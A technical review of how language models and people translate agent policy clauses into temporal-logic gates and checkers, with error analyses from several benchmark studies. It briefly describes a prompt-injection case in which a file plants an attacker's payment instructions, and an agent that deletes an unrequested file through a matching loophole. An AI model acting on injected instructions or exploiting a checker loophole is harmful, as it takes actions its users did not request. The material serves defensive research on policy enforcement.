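The retail policy in the same benchmark tells the agent to authenticate the user "At the beginning of the conversation", by finding the user's ID from an email address or from a name and zip code. From this clause the model extracted a rule that blocks every tool until the agent has authenticated the user. The blocked tools included the two ID lookups, which are the only means of authentication. A customer who wants to return a lamp would get nowhere:

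1. The customer gives her email address. The gate has no authentication on file.
2. The agent calls the lookup by email. The rule covers that tool, so the gate blocks the call.
3. The agent tries the lookup by name and zip code, and the gate blocks that too.
4. The agent writes that it has verified the customer, but the gate ignores the agent's own claims.
5. The customer repeats her email address. Only a successful lookup can lift the block, so nothing changes.

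The agent can still talk but can never use a tool. Yu and colleagues found this pattern in 4 of the 53 candidate rules for retail, and their compiler removed the two lookups from the rule before it went into use.

A temporal formula for the same clause may not show the problem. Let *tool* mean that the agent makes a tool call and *auth* that a call identifies the user, with each call and its result in one step. The formula ¬tool W auth accepts a run that opens with a successful lookup, because it forbids tool calls only before the first step where auth is true, and the lookup happens in that step. A gate has to decide before the call runs, based only on earlier steps. It therefore enforces G(tool → Y O auth), which requires an authentication strictly before every call. Authenticating is itself a tool call, so the first tool call in a run can never meet this requirement, and the formula is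 equivalent to G ¬tool, a ban on all tool calls.

Even ¬tool W auth is too strict. If the agent looks up a mistyped email address, finds nobody, and then succeeds with the name and zip code, the formula rejects the run because the failed lookup is a tool call before authentication. The correct formula is ¬other W auth, where *other* stands for any call except the two lookups.

Used as a gate, the deadlocked rule would block every tool call, so the agent would have no recorded violations. If the same rule graded finished runs, it would fail every run that contains a tool call.

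The model formalized "beginning" as "before anything else" but omitted the second half of the clause, which names the lookups the agent has to make first. A literal reading of the whole clause would have exempted those lookups.

The repaired rule still covers ten tools, including one that fetches product details, so a shopper who asks whether a lamp comes in blue has to identify herself first. The wording supports this, because the clause puts authentication at the start of the conversation. But the clause is presumably meant to protect customers' accounts, and catalogue information doesn't need that protection. The hand-written reference rules don't require authentication for this tool. They also don't require it for the tool that fetches a user's details, where the clause's purpose does apply.

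Two rules can also block each other. For example, one rule might block order lookups until the agent has authenticated the user, while another blocks authentication until the agent has opened an order. An agent could satisfy either rule alone but not both. Yu and colleagues built such a pair from their own vocabulary, and it passed their checks because they test only one rule at a time.

### Rules that cover too many tools

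The model also turned the airline's confirmation clause into candidate rules that guarded eight lookup and calculation tools. An agent would have needed the customer's approval even to check a flight's status. The clause covers only actions that update the database, so this is not a literal reading. The model kept "any actions" but dropped the restriction that follows, so the error could equally be called a missing qualifier.

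Some candidate rules covered every tool because the model had put a wildcard where the tool names belong. When Yu and colleagues switched off the check that rejects such rules, a rule about eligibility for compensation was accepted. Its clause names no tool, but the rule applied to three, including one that books a flight and one that only reads a customer's details. If the rule blocks those tools whenever a customer is ineligible for compensation, most customers could not book a flight.

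A rule can also be too broad because the tool it restricts does more than the clause covers. For example, the basic-economy ban on flight changes also blocks permitted cabin changes. A gate could distinguish the two by comparing the flights in the call with those already in the reservation.

The hand-written rules have the same fault, so comparing the compiled rules with them did not expose it. On recorded conversations, the hand-written rules refused all 228 airline calls that the compiled rules refused, including the cabin changes. The hand-written checker therefore counted 10 permitted cabin changes among the unguarded agent's 234 violations. Without those 10, the violation rate falls from 66.3% to 63.5%.

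A rule that goes beyond the sentence it cites can still be correct. One retail rule blocks four tools whenever an order is not pending, but cites the sentence "Generally, you can only take action on pending or delivered orders". A reviewer who read only that sentence would call the rule invented, because the sentence begins with "generally" and allows action on delivered orders. However, all four tools have "pending order" in their names, so the stricter condition fits their purpose. The compiler merely cited a sentence that does not justify it.

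### Conditions that nobody can meet

The airline tasks have no tool for authenticating a customer, yet the compiler's model proposed rules that block calls until the customer is authenticated. A larger commercial model proposed the same kind of rule for all 14 airline tools, which would have blocked every call. Yu and colleagues call such conditions unsatisfiable.

The effect is the same as in the retail deadlock, but the fix is different. The retail condition makes sense once the rule stops blocking the two lookups, whereas no tool in the airline system can ever meet the condition, so that rule has to be removed. Whether the model invented the airline rule depends on the policy text behind it. A model might stretch an instruction to ask for a customer number into a duty to authenticate, which would be a very loose reading of the text rather than an invention.

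A translator can find the fault only by comparing the formula with the agent's list of tools. A satisfiability check on G(tool → O auth) does not reveal it, because a run without tool calls makes the formula true.

People also write conditions that cannot be met. Yu and colleagues wrote the policy for AgentDojo's banking tasks themselves, and their first version required the account holder to confirm each change in a separate message. The user in these tasks gives one instruction and sends no further messages, so confirmation was impossible. They changed the clause to require that the user's own messages ask for the change. The original clause would have been reasonable at a real bank, where customers can answer questions.

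### Duties and conditions without any words behind them

In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa put formulas with an implication missing from the requirement in a separate class, and they count seven cases. A common way to add such an implication is to read "if" as "if and only if". Consider the clause *if a flight is more than three hours late, give the customer a meal voucher*. With one step per customer, the formula is G(late → voucher). A translator may add G(¬late → ¬voucher), which flags an agent for giving a voucher to a passenger whose flight was two hours late, although the clause doesn't forbid this. The airline might still have intended the ban to control spending, but only the airline can confirm that.

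Models can invent duties when they judge an agent directly instead of writing a checker. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this when it judged airline calls for Yu and colleagues. The policy forbids a cabin change if the customer has already flown any flight in the reservation. The model treated this prohibition as a duty to check, which the clause does not mention. In seven cases, it objected to a change because the agent had not checked whether the customer had flown any of the flights, although all of them were still in the future.

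Models can also write rules that depend on invented facts. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy cite earlier work in which models made up entities and inferred attributes that did not exist. Suppose a hospital's policy is *doctors may read charts*, and the generated rule allows access only if the doctor's department matches the patient's. If the hospital's system doesn't store departments, the comparison never succeeds and no doctor can read any charts. If the same condition were added to a ban, the ban would never apply.

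To prevent this, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy give the model a list of the organization's fields and values and forbid it to use any others. Their system will not refer to a department that is not on the list, even if the policy implies one. If the policy does depend on departments, someone must add the field before the generated rule can express the condition.

### Words taken at face value

Checkers can also match the user's words too literally. One AgentDojo rule lets the agent delete a file only if the user has named it. In one run, the user asked the agent to delete file 11, and the gate refused. The agent then deleted file 1, which the gate allowed because the user's message contained the number 1 as a list marker. In another run, the gate refused to create a calendar event because the user had written "add an event" and the gate's list of request verbs didn't include "add". People wrote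 these tests. The file example shows that literal matching can make a checker too permissive as well as too strict.

Ye and colleagues document a related problem with verbs such as "rises", "drops" and "surges". Their logic has an operator, Rise, for crossing a threshold. Rise(current > 75) is true at a step if the current is above 75 at that step but was not at the step before. One requirement in their benchmark is that if the current "surges past 75 amperes", the voltage must have been stable up to then. The reference formula uses the plain condition current > 75, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote Rise(current > 75).

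The paper describes Rise as stronger than the plain threshold. This is true of the condition alone, but the condition is on the left of the arrow, so the whole formula becomes weaker. The table shows an invented run, with an "always" in front of both formulas. (The paper prints them without one, which would limit both tests to the first moment of the record.)

| Step | Current | Voltage | Plain threshold | Rise |
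|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 A | stable | nothing to test | nothing to test |
| 2 | 80 A | stable | passes | passes |
| 3 | 80 A | unstable | **fails** | nothing to test |

The plain version tests the voltage for as long as the current is high, while GPT-5.4's version tests it only at the crossing and accepts this run.

Ye and colleagues call the error temporal-operator hallucination and find it in 30 of GPT-5.4's 75 wrong answers. "Hallucination" is a harsh word for this example, because surging past 75 amperes ordinarily means crossing that level. The model's reading had a basis in the text, though it took the verb too literally. An engineer who cares only about the voltage before a surge might prefer the model's formula. The benchmark follows a stricter convention, under which a requirement needs an event operator only if it explicitly describes a change from one side of the threshold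 to the other.

The same choice arises in agent policies. A bank with the clause *when an account drops below zero, refuse withdrawals* surely wants to refuse withdrawals for as long as the account is overdrawn. A checker that detects only the drop would allow withdrawals from an account that was already overdrawn when the conversation began. When the clause states a goal, the event reading makes the checker too strict. For *charge the battery until it rises above 80%*, a checker that requires the charge to cross 80% would fail a robot whose battery started at 90%.

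### When a stricter rule is right, and what it costs

A reviewer can check a suspicious rule by looking for the words in the policy clause that support each part of it: the condition, the tools it covers and the consequence. In the authentication rule, the clause supports the condition but not the full list of tools, and in the meal-voucher example it supports the duty but not the ban. The reviewer can also try to write down one run in which the guarded action goes ahead. No such run exists if the rule creates a deadlock or its condition is unsatisfiable.

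These tests show that a rule goes beyond the text, but the policy's author may still want it. The sentence *nurses may read prescriptions* does not mention anyone else, yet a hospital expects the system to turn other people away. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy therefore prompt for code that denies access by default, and they list a missing default among the security faults of generated policies. The right default depends on the kind of policy. The ten compiled airline rules can only block calls, so adding a default of denial would block every call.

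A strict reading can also stop an attack. The banking policy allows payments only to recipients whom the user has identified or who appear in the transaction history. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the account number appears only in that file. The gate refuses the payment, which seems too literal because the user did point to the bill. In the attacked version, the file contains an attacker's instructions and account number, and the gate refuses that payment for the same reason. Yu and colleagues had worded the policy so that the agent would show the user such an account number instead of paying it. They therefore intended the refusal, although it also blocks a legitimate bill.

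Extra strictness can sharply reduce the number of ordinary tasks an agent completes. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, one of the compiler's repairs broadened a rule about unnamed recipients to cover channels, web addresses and other targets the user had not named. Successful attacks fell from 15 of 105 test cases to none, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 57.1% to 14.3%, because many of them involve a channel or link that the agent has to find itself.

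Refusing more actions does not always make an agent safer. Palumbo and colleagues compared two policies on AgentDojo that stopped attacks about equally well. Agents completed 62.5% of the harmless tasks under their policy, which tracks the origin of data, compared with 33.2% under a conventional information-flow policy and 83.7% with neither policy.

Extra strictness does less harm when the agent can act on a refusal. On the airline tasks, Yu and colleagues' gate refused 226 calls, 61% of them for lack of a confirmation, which the agent could then request. With the gate, the agent's chance of completing a task in both of two attempts rose from 27.4% to 40.6%. In the Slack tasks, the user gives a single instruction, so the agent cannot ask the user to name a channel. A rule that adds one question to a live conversation can therefore make a task impossible for an agent that works alone.

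## Errors that appear when a clause becomes checker code

The clause *do not issue a refund until the user's identity is verified* can be correctly formalized as ¬refund W verified, but a checker also needs code that determines from the agent's record at which steps *refund* and *verified* are true. The clause leaves several decisions to whoever writes that code.

| Decision | Plausible answers for the refund clause |
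|---|---|
| Which call is the action? | the refund tool, or also a cancellation that pays money back automatically |
| Which field holds the fact? | the customer ID in a lookup result, or a "verified" flag on the account |
| Whose statement is evidence? | the lookup tool's, the customer's or the agent's |
| When is the verdict due? | before each refund, or at the end of the conversation |

### Which tool call counts as the action

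If a checker counts only calls to the refund tool as a *refund*, it misses money paid out when the agent cancels a booking. Li and colleagues handle a similar problem with file access. An agent can read the same file through a shell command, a dedicated tool or one field of a larger request, so their monitor converts all three into the same kind of event before applying a rule. The monitor cannot detect what happens inside an opaque script.

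Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, had language models match passages of an airline policy to the tools they govern. Other models then wrote a guard for each tool, a function that runs before the tool. Measured against a manual matching for 14 tools, GPT-4o found 77% of the relevant passages, and 88% of the passages it picked were correct. A score combining the two measures fell from 0.80 to 0.65 when unrelated retail rules followed the policy. If the model misses a passage, the tool's guard lacks the condition or exception in that passage.

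The code must also specify whether a failed call counts. A gate has to treat a refund as an action as soon as the agent attempts it, because the outcome isn't known yet. But a verification should count only if it succeeded, because otherwise a lookup that finds nobody would unlock the refund. Code that treats every call the same way will get one of these cases wrong. Yu and colleagues' hand-written checker counts calls that the tool rejected. Of the ten permitted cabin changes that it counted as violations, six had failed and changed nothing.

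### Arguments that the tool does not accept

An argument mismatch occurs when a rule needs an argument that the guarded tool doesn't have. Suppose a rule about payees and addressees looks for an argument called `recipient`, but the email tool calls its argument `recipients`:

```
holds(condition, call):
    if "recipient" is not among call.arguments:
        return false
    return condition(call.arguments["recipient"])

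precondition rule:
    if not holds(recipient_is_known, call): block

prohibition rule:
    if holds(recipient_is_unknown, call): block
```

The function returns false for every email before checking an address. The precondition rule therefore blocks all emails, including those to known recipients, and the agent can do nothing to satisfy it. The prohibition rule never blocks an email. With the correct argument name, the two rules would make identical decisions.

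The prohibition version occurred in the compiler that Yu and colleagues adapted for AgentDojo. The compiler attached a condition that needs `recipient` to the email tool, but also to the tools for calendar events and file deletion, which have no recipient. On the office tasks, this made five of the six links between a rule and a tool inactive. The agent completed 87.5% of ordinary tasks with these rules, the same share as with no gate. Testing only ordinary tasks would therefore have made the rules seem harmless, even though most of them did nothing.

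On the customer-service tasks, the mismatch affected 8 of 79 candidate rules for the airline and 1 of 53 for retail. A larger commercial model produced it in 6 of 91 airline candidates. Five of those six attached an insurance clause to the tool that changes baggage, and the smaller model attached the same clause to the tool that changes flights. In the retail case, an instruction to collect all items into a list was attached to the tools for changing an address and a payment method, neither of which takes a list of items.

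Yu and colleagues write that these customer-service rules would block permanently. But the retail rule is a prohibition, so it blocks only if its condition comes out true. This could happen if the code treats a missing list as having zero items and reports that the count is wrong. The effect of a mismatch therefore depends on both the rule's type and what its condition returns when it finds no value.

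| Result when the value is missing | Precondition rule | Prohibition rule |
|---|---|---|
| false | blocks every call | never blocks |
| true | never blocks | blocks every call |

### Other missing facts, and guards that crash

A correctly named fact can also be missing because nobody has recorded it. In the Datalog policies of Palumbo and colleagues, any fact that the engine cannot derive counts as false, so the effect of a missing fact depends on whether the rule negates it. One example rule denies a protected call if there is *not* an approval on record, so an unrecorded approval blocks the call. Their rule against leaking secrets applies only if the message's data is labelled as sensitive, so a message with unlabelled secrets goes out. If no rule allows or denies an action, a default chosen by the operator applies.

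One of their airline rules contains both kinds of condition. It denies a cancellation if the customer has given a certain kind of reason, the agent has retrieved the reservation, and no ground for cancelling it is on record. If the agent skips the retrieval, the second condition is false and the rule does not apply. On its own, the rule would let that cancellation through, so the policy also needs a rule that requires the agent to retrieve the reservation.

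In Li and colleagues' policy language, a condition is false if it refers to an argument that the event lacks. Suppose a rule allows a file transfer only after a check of the same file. If the rule's description of the transfer refers to a missing argument, the rule never applies. If the description of the check does, no check ever counts, and the monitor blocks every transfer.

Guards written as ordinary code can fail before they reach a decision. Zwerdling and colleagues tested their generated guards on 25 permitted and 36 forbidden calls. Guards written by GPT-4.1 passed 82% of the tests on average when people had matched the policy to the tools, and 75% when GPT-4o had. With human matching, averages for individual tools ranged from 54% to 100%. The guards failed more often on permitted calls. Zwerdling and colleagues attribute this to hallucinated code that keeps a guard from running to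 the end, regardless of the test case.

If the guard crashes on a permitted call, the test fails, just as it would if the guard refused the call. If the tests for forbidden calls also count any crash as a refusal, a guard that always crashed would pass 36 of the 61 tests, or 59%. Reports should therefore give separate pass rates for permitted and forbidden calls.

### Whose statement counts as evidence

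Suppose the policy requires the customer's approval for a refund. The customer asks how long a refund would take, and the agent writes "the user has approved the refund" and issues the refund. Code that searches the whole conversation for "approved" accepts this run. Yu and colleagues' gate ignores the agent's own claims, so it would not accept the run.

Code that searches only the user's turns for a "yes" can still accept the wrong one, because the customer may have been answering "Can I help with anything else?" To prevent this, the airline policy requires the agent to list the details first, but Yu and colleagues left that requirement out of their hand-written checker because they considered it impossible to check mechanically. This omission accounted for 19 of the 77 disagreements between the checker and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

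The right source also depends on the fact being checked. A customer's message is the best evidence that she approves a refund, but it is poor evidence of her identity or of whether the airline cancelled her flight. Those facts should come from a login or a tool result. Tool results help only if code can interpret them, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that tools returning only free text would weaken their gate.

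A related mistake confuses the role of a message with a person's identity. Chat software labels each message with a role, such as "user", "assistant" or "tool", to show which side of the conversation it came from. For the clause *only the account holder may approve a refund*, a translator might write `message.role == "user"`. This accepts an approval from the account holder's son if he is typing in the same chat. A precondition that instead tests for the account holder's name, `message.role == "Anna Schmidt"`, blocks every refund because no message has that role.

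Palumbo and colleagues' monitor derives a person's identity and permissions from validated credentials rather than message roles. Their rules can also specify which agent an approval belongs to. In a multi-agent drug-safety system, an agent must obtain a supervisor's approval before it queries a database of drug labels. The code ties each approval to one session of one agent, so a new session needs a new approval. This led to 40 refusals in 15 trials. The agents then requested approval and retried, and all 15 trials ended with the correct answer. "Obtain approval before querying the database" could also mean one approval for the whole job, in which case many of these refusals would be false alarms.

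### Verdicts before the run has ended

The formula G(fail → F notify) correctly checks the clause *if a payment fails, notify the user* on a finished record, but a checker that evaluates it after every step raises false alarms. As soon as a payment fails, the record contains a failure but no notification yet, so the formula is false even though the agent may be about to notify the user.

Whether a verdict can be final during a run depends on the form of the clause:

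| Formula | Can a violation be final before the end? | Can compliance be final before the end? |
|---|---|---|
| G ¬leak | yes, at the first leak | no, a leak may still come |
| ¬refund W verified | yes, at a refund with no earlier verification | yes, once verification happens |
| F log | no, the log entry may still come | yes, once the entry is made |
| G(fail → F notify) | no, a notification may still come | no, another payment may fail |

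In Bhat and colleagues' *interwhen*, such cases get the verdict "unknown". Any remaining "unknown" still has to become a final verdict when the run ends, and the paper's definitions suggest different verdicts. It defines a run as compliant if no rule ever returned false, so an agent that never sent the notification would pass. But it also defines a compliance score as the share of rules satisfied, and an "unknown" doesn't satisfy a rule. For a duty like this one, the code should change "unknown" to "violated" at the end of the run.

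An "unknown" result can also hide an argument mismatch. In *interwhen*, a verifier returns "unknown" whenever a required value is missing, and the system corrects the agent only when a verifier returns false. If the generated code looks up a field under the wrong name, the verifier would return "unknown" at every step and never trigger a correction.

A deadline lets a checker reach a verdict earlier. Li and colleagues' language can require a response within a fixed number of events, and once that many events have passed without one, the agent can no longer undo the violation. A developer can also turn a duty into a precondition, for example by blocking the tool that closes a support ticket until the agent has notified the user. This works only if the agent tries to close the ticket. Zwerdling and colleagues, whose guards run only before tool calls, list as a limitation that such guards cannot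 detect when an agent fails to make a call the policy requires.

### Values that a model extracts from the record

When a value appears only in free-form reasoning, *interwhen* prompts a separate copy of the agent's own model to extract it from the text so far. Bhat and colleagues say their guarantees hold only if this extraction is correct, and they note that reasoning text can contain hypotheses and backtracking.

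Suppose an agent considers a $480 refund, then notices a nonrefundable $50 fee and settles on $430. If the side copy reads the text before the agent revises the amount, it may extract 480, and a correct verifier will flag a refund the agent never meant to pay. The system would then discard the text written since that point and have the agent continue with the verifier's feedback. After five such corrections, the system returns "No solution", so a repeated extraction error could end a compliant run without an answer.

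Extraction can also make a checker too weak. If the agent wrongly treats a change as confirmed by the customer, a copy of the same model may extract "confirmed" from the same text. Even a correctly coded verifier then treats the agent's claim as evidence. Bhat and colleagues check data-changing tool calls before they run. Values parsed from the call itself don't have this problem, but the customer's consent is not one of the call's arguments.

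Checker code can give a wrong verdict even after it has been formally proved correct. Yu and colleagues describe another system, VeriGuard, that proves generated policy functions correct against formal contracts. At run time, a language model maps the agent's data onto the functions' arguments. If the model passes the flight price where a function expects the refund amount, the proof still holds but the verdict can be wrong.

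### Coarse propositions

An atomic proposition is coarse if its name stands for several conditions that the formula does not show. In G(cancel → eligible), *eligible* stands for all the difficult parts of the airline's cancellation rules. Two developers could write this formula, and one could forget to check for travel insurance in the code for *eligible*. A logical comparison would show that their formulas are equivalent, although their checkers give different verdicts.

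A rule from Palumbo and colleagues denies a booking with checked bags if the customer has not asked for bags. Its condition, `UserRequestedBags()`, takes no arguments, so it cannot depend on the number of bags in the booking call. If the customer asks for one bag and the agent books three, the condition is true and this rule does not deny the booking. A more precise condition would compare the number requested with the number booked.

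Another of Palumbo and colleagues' rules, which controls when a coding agent may push its changes to a shared repository, has a finer condition. It requires security scans to come after the edits and to cover them. The obvious translation of *run a security scan before pushing* is ¬push W scanned, which accepts the run scan, edit, push even though nobody scanned the edit.

A translator limited to a fixed list of conditions can be no more precise than the list. Yu and colleagues give their compiler 34 named conditions for three customer-service domains. They had to add new conditions when they moved from AgentDojo's banking tasks to its Slack tasks, because the existing ones could not express a rule about web addresses the user had not named. A missing condition is easier to notice if the compiler reports that it cannot translate the clause, as Li and colleagues' system does for clauses it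 cannot connect to the recorded events.

Splitting a coarse proposition can introduce errors too. Zwerdling and colleagues' pipeline breaks complex rules into small policy items, especially where "or" joins the conditions, and implements each item as a separate function. A tool call can proceed only if all of its functions succeed. Suppose the pipeline splits *a booking can be cancelled within 24 hours, or if the airline cancelled the flight* into one function for each ground. A customer who booked an hour ago on a flight that is still operating meets the first condition but not the second, so the checks block a cancellation that the policy allows. Zwerdling and colleagues' published cancellation example avoids this error by keeping the alternatives in one policy item, where a single function can test them.

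## Ambiguous clauses, human misreadings and wrong reference answers

Evaluators usually count an error against the model when its formula is not equivalent to the reference formula. Often the model did misread a clear clause, but the clause may instead be ambiguous, the reference may be wrong, or the two formulas may use different propositions. An equivalence test can't distinguish these four cases.

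| Clause | Reference | Model's formula | Reason for the mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refund until identity is verified | ¬refund W verified | F verified | The model missed the only sensible reading |
| Two-factor login will turn on | F on | ¬on ∧ F on | The clause has two readings |
| No refund until identity is verified | ¬refund U verified | ¬refund W verified | The reference is wrong |
| No refund until identity is verified | ¬refund W verified | ¬payout W id_checked | The propositions have different names |

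In the second row, the reference formula accepts a run in which the account has two-factor login from the start. The model's formula requires a switch from off to on, so it rejects that run.

### How well people read and write LTL

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) tested people's understanding of LTL in four rounds. In the first, 90 students on a university logic course wrote translation questions and answered each other's. In the second, 57 students on the next year's course took a fixed test built from the questions that had exposed the most misconceptions. In the third, 29 researchers who already knew some LTL, most of them in formal methods, were given a random selection of the questions. Finally, 11 more students took a version of the test while explaining their reasoning aloud.

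The fixed test had three tasks: deciding whether a trace satisfies a formula, translating LTL into English, and translating English into LTL. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 interviewed students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula and trace | at least 12% | at least 3% | at least 14% |
| LTL to English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| English to LTL | 47% | 28% | 47% |

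The first row is the study's count of classified errors divided by the number of answers. In every group, writing formulas, which is what a policy translator has to do, produced about twice as many errors as putting them into English.

The most common error with traces was reading strong until as weak until. Given Red U Blue and a trace in which the blue light never comes on, many participants answered that the trace satisfies the formula. This misreading accounts for 29 of the 64 classified errors among the 57 students and 9 of the 14 among the interviewed students. Two of the 29 researchers also made it. That share is larger than it seems, because each researcher answered only four trace questions and only about half of them would have seen any given question.

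The same misreading occurred when participants translated formulas into English. Some translated (Red U Blue) ∧ G Red as "Red is always on", leaving out that the blue light must come on at some point. When participants wrote formulas themselves, only two answers showed the misreading. This is weak evidence that people choose the right "until" when they write, because none of the five English sentences called for weak until. The closest sentence described a red light that may be on at first but then goes off for good, and strong until is correct there.

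The most frequent error in writing formulas was omitting the "always" operator, G. One sentence began "Whenever the Red light is on, it is off in the next state", and some participants translated it without the G, so their formulas tested only the first step. Four of the researchers' answers contained a different error. One of them, for a light that is on in exactly one state, was F(Red ∧ X G ¬Red). The same formula for *issue exactly one refund* would accept the run refund, refund, end, because no refund follows the second one.

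### Misunderstood logic or misunderstood English

A person may write a wrong formula because they misunderstand an operator or because they read the sentence differently from its author. Greenman and colleagues used a separate category, "reasonable variant", for formulas that are correct under an unintended reading. For "Blue will turn on" they expected F Blue, but some students wrote ¬Blue ∧ F Blue, which requires the light to be off first. The category contains 18 answers from the 57 students, or about 13% of that group's wrong answers. After the researchers reworded some questions, only one answer from the later, smaller groups was a reasonable variant.

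Ye and colleagues judged a similar choice more harshly, calling GPT-5.4's reading of "surges past 75 amperes" a hallucination. The students and the model had both read a verb of change as a change, so some of the other errors classed as hallucinations may also be reasonable variants.

Gordon, in *Linguistic Theories Coincide with Misformalization in Temporal Logic*, looked for such causes in the incorrect formulas from the last two rounds. He found that features of ordinary English could explain 12 of the researchers' 15 mistakes and 12 of the students' 25. Two of these features matter for policy clauses:

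- **One occasion or a standing rule.** "The door will open when you approach" can describe a single visit or every visit. A translator who has a single visit in mind will leave out the "always".
- **"And" meaning "and then".** *Verify the customer and issue the refund* implies an order that the word "and" does not strictly express. The formula F verified ∧ F refund accepts a run in which the refund comes first.

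The counts cover mistakes that these features could explain, whether or not the features caused them. Gordon alone classified the answers and acknowledges that some may have been random slips. The explanation is also less convincing for some sentences. For example, two researchers omitted the "always" from a sentence that begins with "Whenever", even though that word rarely refers to a single occasion.

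### Similar errors, possibly different causes

Danso and colleagues built one of their test sets, with 306 items, from the material in *Little Tricky Logic*, so people and models have worked on similar sentences. Both judge traces more accurately than they write formulas, and both often give a temporal operator the wrong scope. However, models sometimes wrote "eventually" for "always" or the reverse, whereas people rarely swapped operators and more often added an unnecessary one.

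A person and a model may write the same wrong formula for different reasons. A student who thinks U is weak would translate the refund clause as ¬refund U verified, believing the formula accepts a run with neither a refund nor a verification. A model might write the same formula because "until" usually goes with U in the examples it learned from, or because the prompt does not include W. Teaching the meaning of U would help the student, but the model may need different examples or a prompt that includes W.

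Greenman and colleagues held the interviews to separate real misconceptions from slips. They also note that a correct formula can hide a misconception. For example, (p U q) ∧ F q is equivalent to p U q, but someone who adds F q may believe that U is weak. Researchers can also ask a model for its reasons, but its explanation is more generated text and may not reflect how it arrived at the formula.

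Gordon suggests that language models probably share people's weak points, since other studies have found that models struggle with implied meaning and expressions of time. He did not test any models.

### Wrong reference formulas

Specialists also make mistakes when they assess other people's formulas. *Little Tricky Logic* describes (G Red) U ¬Red, a common wrong answer, as unsatisfiable. But p U q is true whenever q is true at the first step, so every trace that starts with the red light off satisfies this formula.

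Ye and colleagues found a wrong reference in their own benchmark. The requirement is that a robot arm stay within 5 cm of a target point whenever its height is below 10 cm. The reference instead confines the arm to a square that extends 5 mm from the target on each side, so it rejects an arm 2 cm from the target, which the requirement permits. A model that correctly formalized the 5 cm radius would be marked wrong.

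Most references in this benchmark come from templates, which fix the formula before a language model writes a sentence for it. Ye and colleagues suspect a faulty conversion or template in the robot-arm case. Their automatic grader would not reliably catch such a mistake, because it treats two thresholds as equal if they differ by no more than 0.1. If that tolerance is absolute, it is 10 cm for positions in metres, so the grader would accept a square ten times as wide as the reference but reject the correct circle because it has a different structure.

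The grader also rejects correct formulas that are written differently from the reference. To measure this, Ye and colleagues had people recheck 100 randomly chosen English examples.

| Model | Correct by automatic matching | Correct according to people |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonSTL | 51% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 31% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26% | 53% |

ReasonSTL, which was trained on this benchmark, leads Claude by 25 points under automatic matching but has no lead when people judge the meaning. Much of its lead therefore seems to come from learning the benchmark's way of writing formulas. If the 100 examples are typical, more than a third of the Claude answers that the grader marked wrong were acceptable.

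People can recognize the robot-arm error by comparing two lengths. They are more likely to overlook a single questionable operator in a reference, such as the strong until in the one for navigation requirement Req02. Some clauses also need more than one reference. For example, the airline's confirmation rule can be read as requiring confirmation for each action or for a batch. Ye and colleagues recommend multiple references for future benchmarks because one requirement can have several reasonable formalizations.

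### The same fact under different names

If the reference is ¬refund W verified and the model writes ¬payout W id_checked, a program that compares the formulas treats the four names as unrelated facts. It can find a run that satisfies one formula and violates the other, for example by making *payout* true at the first step and *refund* false throughout. It would report the formulas as "incomparable", although both may express the clause correctly. Danso and colleagues call this the ontological problem.

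Renaming a formula's propositions to match the reference works only if the two sets of propositions correspond one to one. A model could write G ¬unverified_refund, which is correct if some other code decides which refunds are unverified, but no renaming turns it into the reference, ¬refund W verified. An automatic search for a renaming can also accept a wrong formula. The formula ¬verified W refund has the clause backwards, but it becomes identical to the reference if the search swaps the two names.

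A variable name that differs from the reference can be harmless in a benchmark but still prevent a monitor from checking the condition. In one example from Ye and colleagues, the reference formula uses `rpm` for a rotational speed and a model's formula uses `rotational_speed`. A person comparing the formulas can see that they mean the same thing, but a monitor that receives only `rpm` can't evaluate the model's condition.

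Evaluators can avoid much of the problem by giving the model a list that assigns a proposition to each phrase. Danso and colleagues tested this with Claude 4.5 on their 56 security requirements. When the model had no list, people matched its propositions by hand to those in the reference before comparing the formulas. The table shows the percentage of formulas equivalent to the reference.

| Prompt | With the list | Without the list |
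|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 53.1% | 47.2% |
| Instructions and three examples | 37.5% | 44.4% |
| Model revises its first answer | 59.4% | 40.0% |

Danso and colleagues conclude that correct propositions matter much more for security requirements than for general ones. However, the list of correct propositions lowered the score when the prompt included examples. The percentages also leave out formulas that the model checker could not compare with the reference. Those in the first row are consistent with 17 equivalent formulas out of 32 with the list and 17 out of 36 without it. If those are the real counts, the list did not increase the number of correct formulas under that prompt, and each score leaves out at least 20 of the 56 requirements. Reporting the number of correct formulas out of all 56 as well would be more informative.

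Many models trained specifically for LTL translation accept only a sentence, so an evaluator cannot give them a list. Danso and colleagues recommend that future models of this kind also accept a list.

### Agreement on every decision

Comparing a formula with a reference shows only whether the two formalizations agree, and either could still differ from the policy's text. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google, several universities and other organizations, proposes a criterion called mutual entailment. It requires the text and the formal policy to agree on what to authorize in every state the deployed system can reach.

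The paper argues that nobody can check this criterion directly because natural language is ambiguous at every level. For example, the refund clause does not specify whether a cancellation still counts once the airline has reinstated the flight, so the formal policy has no definite decision to match. A language model could choose a reading and compare the formal policy with it, but any such automated judgment is probabilistic.

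The paper therefore proposes three ways to relax the criterion, each of which is still an open research problem:

- **Grounding:** Define the terms and actions that the text takes for granted, such as which data is "sensitive" and which sites are trusted. Agreement is well defined only relative to these definitions.
- **Checkability:** Restrict how people write the text and the formal policy, so that an automated comparison becomes reliable enough to be useful.
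- **Synthesis:** Build translators that come with a limit on how far the formal policy can diverge from the text, and that can update the policy as the agent's task changes.

Even if someone could check the criterion, it would suit gates better than checkers that grade finished runs. Both ¬refund U verified and ¬refund W verified would meet it, although the first is too strong for grading. The criterion also does not cover duties such as *if a payment fails, notify the user*, because an agent that does not notify the user never requests authorization.

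## How often each error occurs, and in which models

Four studies count how often language models mistranslate rules. The share of faulty output ranges from 13% to more than half, largely because the studies used different texts and counted different things as errors.

| Study | Source text | Output counted | Judge | Faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb and Ochoa | 15 software requirements | 450 formulas from six models | people, by meaning | about 25% |
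| Danso and colleagues | 447 short sentences | formulas from seven models | a model checker, against one reference | 53% to 76%, depending on the method of counting |
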